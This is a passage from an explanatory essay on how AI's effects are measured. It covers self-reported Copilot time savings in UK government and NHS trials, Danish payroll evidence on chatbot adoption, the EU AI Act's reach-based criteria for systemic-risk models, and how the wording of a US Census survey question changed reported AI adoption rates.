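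Random allocation kept enthusiasts from claiming most of the licences, but the 60-minute figure still relied on users' estimates of their own time. Tax officials may also have fewer documents to draft than staff elsewhere, which may explain part of the gap between 12 and 26 minutes.

A broader survey also suggests more modest savings. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27% of staff in the Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The trial's 26 minutes a day would save a full-time worker more than two hours a week. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because it covered civil servants generally, including people who had no Copilot licence or never used AI. But applying the 26-minute figure to every official could greatly overstate the savings.

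NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, from June 2026, announced Copilot for 505,000 staff and cited a trial with more than 30,000 workers suggesting that it could save an average of 43 minutes a day. However, Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relays a Private Eye report on a freedom of information request, states that the figure came from 86 case studies nominated by participating organisations. The same document reportedly also included an estimate of four hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day.

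If that account is right, the number of participants, 30,000, does not indicate how precise the estimate is. Organisations asked to nominate case studies will tend to pick successes, so the average describes successful users rather than typical ones.

### Testing self-reports against Danish pay records

Researchers can use tax and payroll records to look for effects of AI without relying on users' impressions. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of Danish workers to administrative records of their earnings and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks.

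Chatbot users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a standard 37-hour Danish week. This is close to the figure from the British tax authority.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. Uptake was 83% among workers whose employers encouraged it and 47% among the rest, but they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The original paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%, and a later revision puts the limit at 2% after two years.

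This is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed pay or working hours in these jobs by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about whether they saved time, because saving time may not raise a worker's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains turned into higher earnings. If a worker saves 3% of her time and receives 5% of the gain, her pay rises by 0.15%, or 45 kroner on a monthly salary of 30,000. A study that can only rule out changes above 1% would not detect an effect that small.

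Pay also tends to adjust slowly, since many employers set it once a year or through collective agreements. Meanwhile, the employer may keep the gain as extra output or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Recorded hours may not change either, because a salaried worker who finishes a report early usually stays at work. In the British work and pensions trial, 89% of the users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade took a lunchtime walk, a benefit that would not appear in payroll records.

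AI can also create work that uses up some of the time it saves. In the Danish study, about 8% of workers said chatbots had given them new tasks, and some of them did not use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used chatbots for their homework.

The Danish records therefore neither confirm nor refute the 3% saving. Workers may have overestimated their savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or they may have estimated correctly without earning more as a result. To find out which is true, researchers would have to time similar work with and without AI and check its quality, as the Department for Business and Trade did on a tiny scale.

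### Counting users to measure exposure

Regulators can use uptake without assuming that popular systems work well. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm that could spread widely through the economy or society. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

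The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the annex presumes once the company has made it available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

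Passing 10,000 business users therefore establishes only one of several factors that the Commission weighs in deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. The annex lists capability separately, with evidence such as benchmark results and the model's autonomy. A model could have wide reach but mediocre abilities, or the reverse.

Reach matters because even a reliable model makes many errors if people use it enough. Suppose one model answers a million questions a month and gets 1% wrong, while another answers a billion and gets 0.1% wrong. The second model has a tenth of the error rate but makes a million errors a month, compared with 10,000 for the first. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to examine the second model first, even though a customer choosing between the two should prefer it.

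The number of registered business users is still a rough measure of exposure. A company that opened an account and never returned counts the same as one that sends a million queries a day. A developer whose app serves ten million people may count as a single business user. If a company publishes a model's weights, many of the businesses that run the model may never register with anyone. Query volumes and the kinds of decisions people use the model for would measure exposure better, but they are harder for a regulator to obtain.

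### How a survey question changes the adoption rate

To track AI use across the whole economy, governments usually have to survey firms, and the wording of the question can affect the results as much as any change in what the firms do. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into groups and surveys each group in turn. It asks whether the business has used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm that answers yes counts once, whether one employee tried a chatbot or AI runs its whole warehouse.

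The broader wording that the bureau adopted in November 2025 can change a firm's answer even if the firm's use of AI hasn't changed. For example, if a furniture maker's office manager writes marketing emails with a chatbot, she could correctly answer no to the old question, since AI plays no part in making the furniture, but she should answer yes to the new one.

Under the old wording, reported adoption took about two years to rise from under 4% of firms to about 10%. The new wording raised it to more than 17% within weeks. Joining the two series would show a sudden boom in AI use at the end of 2025, mostly because the wording changed.
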